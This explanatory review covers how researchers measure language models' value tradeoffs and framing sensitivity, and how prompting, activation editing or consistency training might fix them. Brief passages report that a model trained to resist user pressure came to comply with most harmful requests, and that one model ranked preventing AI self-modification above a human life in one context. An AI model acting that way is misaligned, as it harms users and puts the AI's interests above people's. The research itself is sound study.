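A single recommendation reveals little about how much a judge values one good compared with another. Researchers have therefore put thousands of choices to language models and inferred a scale of values that would explain them. This scale yields exchange rates between goods, and a test of invariance would ideally compare these rates. But the published checks mostly concern rankings, and exchange rates can change a lot even when the rankings behind them barely change.

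### Fitting a scale to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Each prompt asked which outcome the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, ran each prompt ten times.

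They then fitted a *Thurstone model*, which psychologists have used since the 1920s. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). In every comparison, each outcome's utility is a random draw from a bell curve with that average and variance, and the outcome with the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

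where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x and y have averages of 1 and 0.5 and variances of 0.5 each, x should win Φ(0.5), or 69%, of the comparisons. Software adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about all of them would take a lot of computation. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection of pairs, fitted the utility model, and then asked mainly about pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

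The fit was better for larger models, and the largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled. When two outcomes were close, some models kept choosing the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging the two orders turns this pattern into a 50–50 split, and it made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fit. Mazeika and colleagues therefore interpret the pattern as indifference.

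### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

To derive exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes that combined a good with a quantity, such as a number of lives in a particular country. For each good X they fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X.

Here b_X is the utility of one unit, and the slope a_X determines how fast utility rises with quantity. Two amounts are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If goods X and Y have the same slope a, this happens when

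N_X ÷ N_Y = exp[(b_Y − b_X) ÷ a].

The best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. For example, invented utilities of 0 for one Japanese life and −0.92 for one American life would produce this ratio if the curves had a slope of 0.4, since exp(0.92 ÷ 0.4) is about 10. Other pairs of countries had larger ratios. The blogger Arctotherium, in *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, quotes a ratio of about 20 to 1 between Nigerian and American lives.

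If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the number of lives being compared. With an American slope of 0.5 and everything else unchanged, one Japanese life would be worth 6.3 American lives, but 1,000 Japanese lives would be worth only about 1,600 American lives.

A model that is almost indifferent between lives in two countries can still have an extreme exchange rate between them if it is also almost indifferent to the number of lives. With variances of 0.5, the invented curves imply that the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 82% of the time. If the slope and the gap were both ten times smaller, at 0.04 and 0.092, the exchange rate would still be 10 to 1, but the model would choose the Japanese life only 54% of the time. It would also choose ten lives over one life in the same country only 54% of the time.

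### What a high correlation shows

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's utilities survived five kinds of change:

- translation into six other languages
- altered capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors
- a reworded question, such as "Which of these choices would you select?"
- different labels for the options, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2
- long software-engineering logs placed before the question

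For each kind, they correlated the utilities from every pair of versions. The correlations were all high, and far above those for randomly generated utilities.

This is good evidence that the broad ordering is stable, but it is weak evidence about exchange rates. Suppose the 500 utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and ten of the outcomes concern American lives and have average utilities. If a change of wording raised those ten utilities by 0.92 and left the others alone, the 10-to-1 ratio would fall to 1 to 1. Yet the correlation between the old and new utilities would be

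1 ÷ √(1 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.92²) ≈ 0.99,

where 0.02 is the share of outcomes that moved. The other 490 outcomes hold the correlation up. To find out whether exchange rates are stable, a tester has to refit the curves under each version and compare the rates themselves.

The five checks also did not test the kind of change that matters most here, such as stating a quantity in a different unit, as a rate instead of a total, or as deaths instead of survivors. The framing check reworded the question but left the outcomes unchanged.

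### Counting people in thousands

A change of units could do a great deal of damage without disturbing any ranking within a good. Suppose a prompt reports lives in units of k, so that with k = 1,000 a table shows 5,000 lives as "5" under the heading "thousands of lives". A model that responds to the quantity n will give it the same utility as before. A model that responds only to the numeral, n ÷ k, will give it

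a ln(n ÷ k) + b = a ln n + (b − a ln k).

The slope is the same, but the intercept has fallen by a ln k. If the prompt counts only American lives in thousands, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life becomes

exp[(0.92 + 0.4 ln 1,000) ÷ 0.4] ≈ 10 × 1,000 = 10,000.

A model might also adjust only partly for the unit. If it responds to n ÷ k^θ, where θ runs from 0 (it responds to the quantity) to 1 (it responds only to the numeral), the exchange rate changes by a factor of k^θ. With θ at one-third, counting in thousands would shift the rate tenfold. Such partial errors are plausible, at least in smaller models, because Sasaki and colleagues found that the models they tested used the number and the unit as separate cues.

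*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits Thurstone utilities to choices about saving people and animals, and checks that saving more members of the same religion, species or country gets a higher utility. The check is sensible, but a model could pass it perfectly with an exchange rate that is off by a factor of 1,000, because five thousand lives rank above two thousand for any θ.

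Using the new unit for both goods can hide the problem too. If the slopes are equal, both intercepts fall by a ln k and the exchange rate stays the same. A test would have to count one good in thousands and the other in single lives, then swap the units.

No published study appears to have done this. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) tests exact conversions, such as 2 metres to 200 centimetres, but on problems with a correct answer. The nearest test of a tradeoff is *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), in which three models chose between hotel rooms on a traveller's behalf. Across 240 choices, the rooms varied in price and in six features, such as the floor and whether the room overlooked the harbour. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature added to a room's appeal and how much each extra dollar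 took away. Dividing the first by the second gives the feature's implied price.

They then converted the room prices from Hong Kong dollars to US dollars, at 0.13 US dollars to the Hong Kong dollar. If a model had given each dollar of the printed price the same weight in either currency, its implied prices would have been 7.7 times higher (1 ÷ 0.13) once converted back to Hong Kong dollars. Instead, they stayed broadly similar. The exceptions included GPT-4o's price for access to the hotel's club, which became more extreme, and one run in which Llama 3.3 70B favoured lower floors.

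This is encouraging, but a model could pass without taking the exchange rate into account. A model that responded only to percentage differences in price would make the same choices in either currency, because HK$3,200 is twice HK$1,600 and US$416 is twice US$208. The estimates were also noisy. Swapping the order of the two rooms moved GPT-4o's price for a harbour view from HK$116 to HK$365 and Llama's from HK$511 to HK$193, so a moderate currency effect would have been hard to see.

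Changing the description of a feature had a much clearer effect. When the prompt also mentioned famous people's boats in the harbour and beautiful sunsets, the implied price of the view almost doubled for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled for the other two models. Leaving out breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the implied price of club access. These descriptions aren't equivalent, since a traveller may well pay more for a sunset or breakfast. But a hotel that writes longer descriptions could gain an advantage over one that offers the same things and mentions them briefly.

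### The same choice in a news article and a Reddit post

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, kept the choice the same and changed the task around it. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, had to choose between two options while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog, or with no task. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

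In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including life expectancy and which country has "better vibes". Trhlik and colleagues tested every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and found a statistically significant difference in 37% of cases. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was also 37%, compared with 10% when they only paraphrased the prompt and 5% when they only changed the temperature. Relative to their own averages, all five models ranked countries in the Global South higher in the video blog and countries in the Global North higher when there was no task.

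The second experiment fitted Thurstone utilities to 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and changes to the AI itself. The rankings in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, but on average across the models, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did not do this for any region when it had no task or was writing a news article or Reddit post.

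Exchange rates varied more across the five contexts than a correlation of 0.96 would suggest. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. For human lives and large sums of money, it was about 1.9 times the lowest.

The size of that shift may partly reflect how it was measured. Trhlik and colleagues calculate an exchange rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set to zero, whereas Mazeika and colleagues compare quantities on fitted curves. A ratio of utilities becomes unstable when the second utility is close to zero, which may explain why the most extreme 5% of pairs shifted by a factor of 38 or more on average. The highest of five estimates will also exceed the lowest even if they differ only by chance.

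Changing the context is also different from changing the summary. Someone writing for Reddit may aim at a different audience from someone writing a school essay, so a model could choose differently in the two contexts without its values having changed. Trhlik and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models adapted to the audience or changed their values. Their results do show that an exchange rate estimated from questions without context may not predict a model's choices when it is doing a task.

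### Asking for a price in two ways

Researchers can also ask a model directly for an exchange rate. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) checked whether prices from two kinds of question agree, testing six models on flights, apartments and hotels. Each prompt included a short description of a customer, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority."

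One kind of question asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. The other gave two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them. If the listed prices are the same, that change should equal the difference between the most the customer would pay for each item. For example, if a customer would pay at most $150 for a basic hotel room and $500 for a luxury one, the luxury room's price should have to rise by $350.

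When the listed prices differ, the calculation has to allow for them. Let U(x) and U(y) be the most the customer would pay for each item, and p and q their listed prices. The change in the second price should be

r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

If the basic room costs $100 and the luxury room $550, r is (500 − 550) − (150 − 100), or −$100, so the luxury room would have to be $100 cheaper. If the model answers −$40 when asked directly, it fails what can be called the *price test* by $60. If it answered +$40, the two methods would even favour different rooms.

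The *path test* uses only the second kind of question. It goes from one offer to the other through an intermediate offer, and the answers for the two steps should add up to the direct answer. Here the intermediate offer could be the basic room at $550. Moving from the basic room at $100 to the same room at $550 should give −$450. If the model answers +$390 for moving from there to the luxury room, the steps add up to −$60, $20 below its direct answer of −$40.

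Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times, always in a new session, and compared the averages. They also looked for the set of item values that best fit all the answers, with no restriction on the value of any item. The dollar figures below are the typical errors that remained after this fit. A test failed if the gap was statistically significant at the 95% level. A reversal is a case where the two methods in the price test clearly favoured different offers.

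| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly) | Hotels (nightly) | Failed path test | Failed price test | Reversals in 48 price tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 | $38 | $109 | 69% | 85% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 | $48 | $104 | 53% | 77% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 | $52 | $106 | 39% | 83% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 | $74 | $128 | 40% | 65% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 | $142 | $198 | 55% | 88% | 5 |
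| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 | $65 | $247 | 6% | 42% | 1 |

The errors were 2% to 6% of the average listed price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The difference is partly due to the design, because the hotel questions involved only three rooms, with ratings from half a star to five stars and prices from $100 to $1,000. Three values had to explain 23 average answers for each customer, while the flight questions had 19 values to explain 38.

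Qwen failed the fewest tests, but it wasn't the most consistent model. Its errors were among the largest, so its answers probably varied so much between runs that fewer gaps could be distinguished from chance.

In a smaller experiment, Ford and colleagues divided a change in travel time or floor area into more steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps grew from 8% of the average price with two steps to 36% with sixteen. Every model did worse with eight or sixteen steps than with two, but the experiment covered only four paths.

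Some failures may be reasonable, because the tests assume that a dollar always matters the same amount and so treat an offer's value as the item's value minus its price. A customer with a firm limit of $300 might name $300 as the most they would pay for either of two expensive rooms and still prefer one of them. The researchers also didn't ask people the same questions, and people's stated prices are often inconsistent too.

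The audit changes the question but keeps each item's description the same, so it doesn't test invariance across descriptions. A model could pass the audit and fail a test of invariance if it valued flights consistently within each format, but $50 higher when the prompt gave travel times in minutes instead of hours. It could also fail the audit and pass a test of invariance if its answers to the two kinds of question were incompatible, but were the same in hours as in minutes. A test of invariance should use the same kind of question for every summary, because switching between them could move the price by $100 a night even if the description had no effect.

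### One set of values or many

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have coherent values, and that these become more coherent as models get larger. Their evidence includes both the models' answers and their internal activity. The researchers could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it processed a description of that outcome, and the predictions were better for larger models. When larger models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

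*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 106 models, each of which answered 150,000 questions across 625 scenarios. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that answers vary from run to run around a centre that is hard to move. They also compared the models with 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other, and about half of the 21 models reported in detail varied less than the people of any single country. But a stable average over 625 scenarios doesn't show that any particular tradeoff is stable, because shifts in different directions could cancel out.

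Khan and colleagues take the opposite view, that a model's stated preferences are largely created by how it is asked. One of their examples is GPT-4o, which switched to "no preference" between countries once it had a neutral option. In another, five models answered survey questions with the answer options in reverse order, or with a number in place of the full text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. Asking models to explain themselves before rating job applicants' cover letters also changed which cultural style they favoured.

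If GPT-4o was nearly indifferent between countries, the "no preference" result is only a small problem for the fitted utilities, which allow for slight preferences. It is a bigger problem for the exchange rates, because a ratio of 10 to 1 may then mostly reflect how little the model's choices depended on the number of lives. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and didn't fit exchange rates, so their experiment can't show whether it does.

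If a model has one set of values and the measurements of it are poor, estimates from different wordings should scatter around the same figure, and averaging more of them should bring a tester closer to it. The evidence for this is mixed. The broad ordering of outcomes survives most changes. But Trhlik and colleagues found systematic shifts, with all five models moving in the same direction in the video blog, so an average over contexts might not describe a model's choices in any of them.

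A defender of stable values can answer that the model was adapting to its audience. A similar reply applies to the Cornell audit, because its prompts asked what a customer would pay, so the inconsistencies are in the model's guesses about someone else. Equivalent summaries would test both views more cleanly. A tester could keep the task, audience and question fixed, change only the units or statistics, and check whether the refitted exchange rates differ by more than they do across repeated runs of the same summary.

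## Changing the prompt or the model's internal activity

If a model's exchange rates depend on the units in the prompt, a developer can make sure the model always receives the same units. Other remedies add a warning to the prompt, ask for several answers, or alter the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. None of these remedies changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training. Some also provide evidence about what causes the effect.

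### Rewriting every summary into one form

*Canonicalization* means rewriting every input into one standard form before the model judges it. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 32 scenarios from FrameBench-HPS, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They replaced the sentence that gave the chance of success or failure with one that gave both, so "a 60% chance that the investment will pay off" and "a 40% chance that it won't" became the same sentence.

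The models' recommendations differed between gain and loss wording in 34.2% of comparisons before the rewrite and 6.7% after it. Loss wording raised the models' risk ratings by an average of 0.363 points on the five-point scale before the rewrite. Afterward, the average shift was −0.010, too small to distinguish from zero.

This result was guaranteed. After the rewrite, the two prompts in each pair are identical, so any remaining differences are repeat variation. The 6.7% is close to the 7.1% rate at which the models disagreed with themselves when the wording stayed the same. If c is the rewriting rule and c(f(s)) = c(g(s)), then

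J(c(f(s))) = J(c(g(s)))

for any judge J, however strongly wording affects it. The experiment therefore reveals little about why the models reacted to the original wording.

The guarantee is still useful. If the city always described its programme in one standard form, the contractor from the earlier example could no longer make money by switching the description between lives and risks, because the judge would read the same text both times.

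But someone has to choose the standard form, and that choice can decide the case. The judge in that example valued the programme at $25 million when the summary was written in terms of lives and $10 million when it was written in terms of risk. If the programme costs $18.25 million, a standard form that uses lives would always get it funded, and one that uses risk would always get it rejected. Both forms make the judge invariant, so invariance gives no reason to prefer either.

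Including both statistics may not be neutral. In one of Jie's experiments, people who saw both a total and a rate judged much as if they had seen only the rate. The order could matter too, and Zhang and colleagues' standard sentence always put the good outcome first. But a fixed form at least lets people argue about it before they know which programmes it will favour.

Canonicalization also can't complete a partial summary. The rewriting program can't turn "deaths halved" into lives saved without the number of deaths, so it should request that number or leave a visible gap. If the program is a language model, it might invent a plausible figure, which the judge would then treat as a fact. It might also convert 0.01% into 1,000 people per million instead of 100. Zhang and colleagues avoided these problems because they built the prompts themselves and knew which sentence to replace.

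Finally, the rewrite discards any hint in the choice of words, such as a user's doubts about a risky investment.

### Warnings and instructions

Zhang and colleagues also kept the original wording but told the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them, regardless of whether the prompt framed the outcome positively or negatively. Recommendations still differed in 22.8% of comparisons, and risk ratings shifted by an average of 0.154. The instruction helped, but much less than rewriting the prompt. The remaining differences are also harder to defend as reasonable inferences about the user, since the model had been told to ignore the framing.

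A vaguer warning has less effect. Wang and Redelmeier (2025), in *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, gave an OpenAI model ten clinical cases, each designed to test for a particular bias. In one condition they added the sentence "Please keep in mind cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning." The responses became 50% longer and mentioned cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%, and none of the biases disappeared. A response that discusses framing at length is therefore weak evidence that framing didn't affect the recommendation.

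An older benchmark had similar results with questions from the US medical licensing exam. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* reports that biased prompts lowered models' accuracy by 10% to 26%. Three strategies for reducing the bias recovered only some of that accuracy.

### Asking for several estimates

Psychologists have found that averaging several estimates from the same person can be more accurate than relying on one. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* tested whether this works for models. In its main experiments, a model gave either one estimate or five estimates with weights, and software calculated the weighted average of the five.

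The effects differed between models. In one test, the models read that an event had happened and then estimated its probability, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's average error by 10.7 percentage points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2.

In another test, models saw an irrelevant number, supposedly from a random-number generator, before estimating a quantity. A score of 0 means the number had no influence, and 1 means estimates moved in full proportion to it. Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95 with one estimate and 0.34 with five, while gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 0.04 to 0.20.

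A later experiment with four models separated the effect of asking for several estimates from the effect of asking for weights. It used problems about base rates and the matched problems described earlier, which gave each group's success or failure rate. The table shows the results in percentage points.

| Instruction | Average error on base-rate problems | Gap between success and failure wording |
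|---|---|---|
| Give one estimate | 5.05 | 9.22 |
| Work through the arithmetic first | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Give several estimates | 7.75 | 0.16 |
| Give several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 4.04 |

Asking for several estimates nearly eliminated the gap between the two wordings but increased the error on base-rate problems. Asking for weights made both results worse. The request for weights must have changed the estimates the models gave, because replacing the weighted averages with plain averages of the same estimates changed the results by less than 0.1 points.

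Several estimates from one response also aren't independent, because the earlier ones are part of the model's input when it generates the next. They are also all based on the same summary, so if the phrase "100 lives saved" makes the programme seem more attractive, it can raise all five estimates.

### Averaging over summaries

A developer could instead ask for one verdict under each of several summaries and average them. Suppose the judge's valuation under summary k is

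v + bₖ + e,

where v is the valuation it would give if wording had no effect, bₖ is the bias from that summary and e is random variation between runs. Averaging over n summaries gives v plus the average of the biases, plus noise that shrinks as the number of runs grows. Biases in opposite directions cancel out, at least partly, but any bias that all the summaries share remains. If every prompt ends with "Do you approve?", for example, a model that favours the word "no" will undervalue the programme under all of them.

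The average also depends on which summaries the developer includes. With valuations of $25 million for lives saved and $10 million for risks, the average is $17.5 million, and the judge rejects the $18.25 million programme. If the developer adds "deaths down from 200 to 100" and the judge values that at $25 million too, the average rises to $20 million and the judge funds the programme. The programme hasn't changed, but two of the three summaries now use counts.

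Averaging therefore has much in common with canonicalization. The developer chooses a standard set of summaries instead of a single standard form, and the system must be able to produce the whole set from whichever summary it receives, which it can't do from a partial one. One advantage of averaging is that the separate verdicts show how much the wording matters. If the judge would fund the programme under one summary and reject it under another, the system can report the disagreement to the user, whereas a canonicalized prompt would hide it.

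### Swapping activations between prompts

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token and passes them to the next layer. Researchers with access to the activations can change some of them partway through the computation and let the model continue. If the answer changes although the prompt hasn't, the altered activations must have caused the change.

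Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *StateSwap* on 5,622 multiple-choice exam questions. One version of the prompt asked for the correct options, and the other asked for the wrong ones. A model that can tell which options are correct should answer both versions correctly. They ended both versions with a new token that had no learned meaning and recorded the activations at that token. They then ran each prompt again, replacing those activations with the ones from the other version. They swapped the activations in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B and layers 21 to 40 of GLM-4-9B, where the two versions were easiest to tell apart.

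The table shows accuracy before and after the swap. The last column shows the share of questions a model got right under both versions, out of those it got right under at least one.

| Model and exam | Asked for correct options | Asked for wrong options | Right under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, general subjects | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 75.5% → 76.6% |
| Qwen, Chinese medical exam | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 78.1% → 81.6% |
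| GLM, general subjects | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 73.0% → 78.2% |
| GLM, Chinese medical exam | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 78.7% → 82.5% |

Several control experiments suggest that the content of the activations mattered. Adding the new token without swapping anything had almost no effect on accuracy. Replacing its activations with zeros or random numbers disrupted the models' responses much more than the swap did. Swapping the activations at the last ordinary token of the original prompt hardly changed the responses.

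The experiment proves that the activations at the added token can influence the answer, but not that they are the reason the two versions normally produce different answers. If they carried the whole difference, swapping them would give each prompt the other's original answers, so the two accuracy figures would trade places and agreement would stay the same. Instead, agreement rose, and in every row both accuracy figures after the swap were higher than either figure before it. The swap seems to have let each run draw on both prompts, a little like averaging over them.

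Gao and colleagues tested that explanation by comparing the swap with ordinary voting. On the medical exam, combining votes from the two original versions gave accuracies of 80.2% for Qwen and 78.9% for GLM. Votes from the swapped runs gave 81.6% and 79.5%. On 1,015 questions, that is a difference of about 14 correct answers for Qwen and 6 for GLM, which is weak evidence that swapping does more than voting.

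Another limitation is that models don't encounter the added token in normal use. When the researchers moved it earlier in the prompt, more than 95% of responses became incoherent or invalid. A framing effect in an ordinary conversation may arise elsewhere in the model.

The exam questions also have correct answers, and the two prompts contain different requests, so the study doesn't test value judgments or equivalent summaries. A researcher could apply the same method to the city programme by recording a model's activations under "100 lives saved", inserting them while the model processes the description of the change in risk, and checking whether the price it gives moves from $10 million towards $25 million. Asking the model how many lives the programme saves, with the same activations inserted, would help separate conversion errors from weighting errors.

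### Removing a framing direction

*Framing Matters* goes further and tries to delete the part of the activations that responds to framing. Its benchmark, Fragile, contains 24,070 scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. The researchers reworded the scenarios by emphasizing a particular value, describing one option's effects as immediate and the other's as long-term, or describing one option more vividly. They designed each change to draw the model away from its original choice.

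Few of these pairs are equivalent summaries. Fragile's illustration redescribes a post with a harmful ideology as a contested idea that raises an open debate, which is emphasis framing at best. Changing when an effect occurs can change the facts, and timing may matter more than anything else in triage. Llama 3.1 8B reversed 79% of its triage decisions after the change in timing, but a sensible doctor might also have reversed some of them. Fragile is therefore better evidence about how wording steers models than about whether they violate invariance.

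To find out how the wording took effect, the researchers used a technique called the *logit lens*, which translates activations from the middle of a computation into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. In the model they illustrate in most detail, the activations of changed and unchanged decisions diverged mainly in the later layers. From the words that appeared, the researchers proposed three pathways:

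- Changes in timing brought up words such as "immediate" and "instantly", which they interpret as a sense of urgency.
- Vivid descriptions brought up "tie" and words that evoke a scene, such as "escape", which they interpret as ambivalence.
- Value-laden retellings brought up only fragments in various languages, which they interpret as a reorganization spread across many of the model's values.

The first interpretation is the most convincing. "Tie" was one of the answers the prompt allowed, so its appearance may only mean that this answer had become more likely. The main evidence for the third pathway is the absence of any readable pattern.

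The proposed remedy, Valign, has three parts. A system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) tells the model to look past urgency, vividness and emotional pull and rely on its core values. The researchers also ask the model which values guide its decisions, record its activations, and extract a direction w from them. They add a multiple of w to the activations at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model:

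h* = h + αw.

Finally, they compare activations with and without the changes in timing and vividness, find the four directions v₁ to v₄ that account for most of the difference, and remove them:

h′ = h* − Σᵢ (h*·vᵢ)vᵢ.

For example, if the activations were two numbers, (3, 4), and the framing direction were (0, 1), the result would be (3, 0), which would erase all the information in the second number.

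The table shows how often the rewording changed a model's decision, averaged over the three kinds of change.

| Model | No remedy | System prompt alone | Full Valign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

For Qwen, the system prompt accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Its position mattered, because similar text at the start or end of the user's message did little for Llama and Mistral. Other remedies seemed to make things worse. When told to evaluate the situation objectively, the models changed their decisions 51% to 53% of the time. Random choices between two options would change 50% of the time, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' answers in general without making them more sensitive to framing.

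Changes in timing reversed 30.2% of Llama's decisions with no remedy and 13.3% with the full Valign method. Without the step that deletes the four directions, they reversed 45.6%, which is causal evidence that those directions affect how Llama responds to timing. But the figure was also low (12.5%) without the step that adds w, so adding w apparently created much of the instability that the deletion then removed. Adding w did help with value-laden retellings, lowering the reversal rate from 28.7% to 12.8%.

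In Llama 3.1 70B, Valign lowered the average rate of changed decisions from 86% to 38%. The starting figure is hard to interpret because something other than framing may have contributed to it. Even vivid descriptions changed 86% of this model's decisions, though they affected the smaller models little more than an ordinary paraphrase did.

Greater stability sometimes came with lower accuracy. In the role conflicts, where the benchmark has a preferred answer, Valign lowered Llama's accuracy by 5 to 14 percentage points and Mistral's by 19 points on value-laden retellings, but raised Qwen's by 1 to 17 points. In triage, accuracy rose slightly in most cases but stayed between 46% and 54%, about the same as guessing between two patients.

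The researchers suggest that a model's own stated values may conflict with the obligations in these problems. The deletion step could also be the cause, because some of the role conflicts involve real emergencies, and a model that has lost its representation of urgency may handle them badly. Deletion could cause a similar problem with the city programme. The difference between a model's activations for "5 cents per resident a day" and "$18.25 million a year" probably reflects the size of the numbers as well as the wording. Deleting that direction might make the model's verdicts match, but might also leave it unable to tell an $18.25 million programme from one that costs ten times as much.

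## Training models to judge equivalent summaries alike

Rewriting prompts helps only while someone keeps doing it, and editing activations, as Valign does, can remove facts along with the framing. A developer could instead use *consistency training*, which changes the model's weights so that its judgments match without either intervention. Researchers have tried this on exam questions, language tasks, resistance to misuse and *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests. No published study appears to have trained a model to make the same tradeoff under equivalent summaries, so most of the evidence comes from related problems.

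### The objective and its choices

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as minimizing

E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))].

Here x is an input, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, f is whatever part of the model's response the developer compares, and d is the distance between the two responses. In the city programme example, x would be the state, and τ₁ and τ₂ could be the summaries in terms of lives and risk.

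The formula leaves the developer several choices. The versions determine which changes the model learns to ignore. The response could be a final answer, a set of probabilities or the model's internal activity. The distance matters because, as with the simple scoring function φ discussed earlier, checking whether two sampled answers match rewards a model for being decisive. A better distance for yes-or-no verdicts is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares the probabilities themselves:

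JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q) ÷ 2 and KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P ÷ M).

A model that answers "fund" 70% of the time under both summaries scores 0, the best possible score. One that answers "fund" 95% of the time under one summary and 75% under the other scores about 0.04.

The developer also has to choose a target. The formula treats the two versions alike, but in practice many methods hold the response to one version fixed and train the response to the other to match it. If a judge values the programme at $25 million under one summary and $10 million under the other, the choice of which response to hold fixed determines which value the judge is trained to give.

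A model that outputs "fund" for every prompt minimizes the objective. Developers therefore usually add another term, such as a reward for correct answers or a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

### Training on the model's own answers

One of the simplest methods is *bias-augmented consistency training*. The developer writes a plain prompt and an altered version that tends to bias the model, for example by adding a user's wrong guess. The model answers the plain prompt, and the developer trains it to give the same answer, y, to the altered one by minimizing

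−Σₜ log P(yₜ | altered prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the answer's t-th token. Nobody has to supply a correct answer.

Other methods match the model's internal activity across the two versions. *Activation consistency training* runs the model on both and minimizes the squared difference between their activations at every layer. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two variants, one that matches intermediate activations inside each layer and one that matches *attention*. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one.

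The sycophancy tests used five open-weight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on a scale where the untrained model scores 1 and lower is better. Matching attention reduced the score to 0.019 and matching intermediate activations reduced it to 0.19, both much better results than training on outputs gave. Training on outputs worked better for faults that develop over a whole response or conversation.

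The benefits sometimes carried over to other problems. Training Gemma 3 27B's outputs on misuse-related prompts also lowered its sycophancy score from 1 to 0.42. But training the same model to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers made it comply with 87% of harmful requests, up from 49%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

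None of these tasks required a model to weigh one good against another, and equivalent summaries would pose two new difficulties. First, there is no neutral version to supply the training target, because "100 lives saved" is no more neutral than a fall in risk from 0.02% to 0.01%. Second, the internal methods compare activations at tokens that the two prompts share. A prompt with a wrong guess added still contains the whole original question, but a summary in lives and a summary in percentages share few important words. A developer could instead match activations at just the closing question, where the wording is identical, but that would be a different experiment.

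### Training toward the majority answer

If there is no reason to prefer one version as the target, the model can be trained toward the majority answer across versions. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, give a model 4 to 15 phrasings of each question. If the model gives the same answer to more than half of them, that answer becomes the target for every phrasing. Where the model gave a different answer or was unsure, an additional loss term pulls its probabilities toward those from the phrasings where it gave the majority answer most confidently. The method skips questions without a majority.

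They tested it on 11 sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another or which ending fits a story. For Qwen2.5-3B, the chance that two randomly chosen phrasings got the same answer rose from 66.9% to 78.5%. Accuracy, measured by F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 8.9 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from voting, since without the additional term, agreement rose just as much and F1 rose by 8.4 points. Llama 3.2 3B improved by similar amounts.

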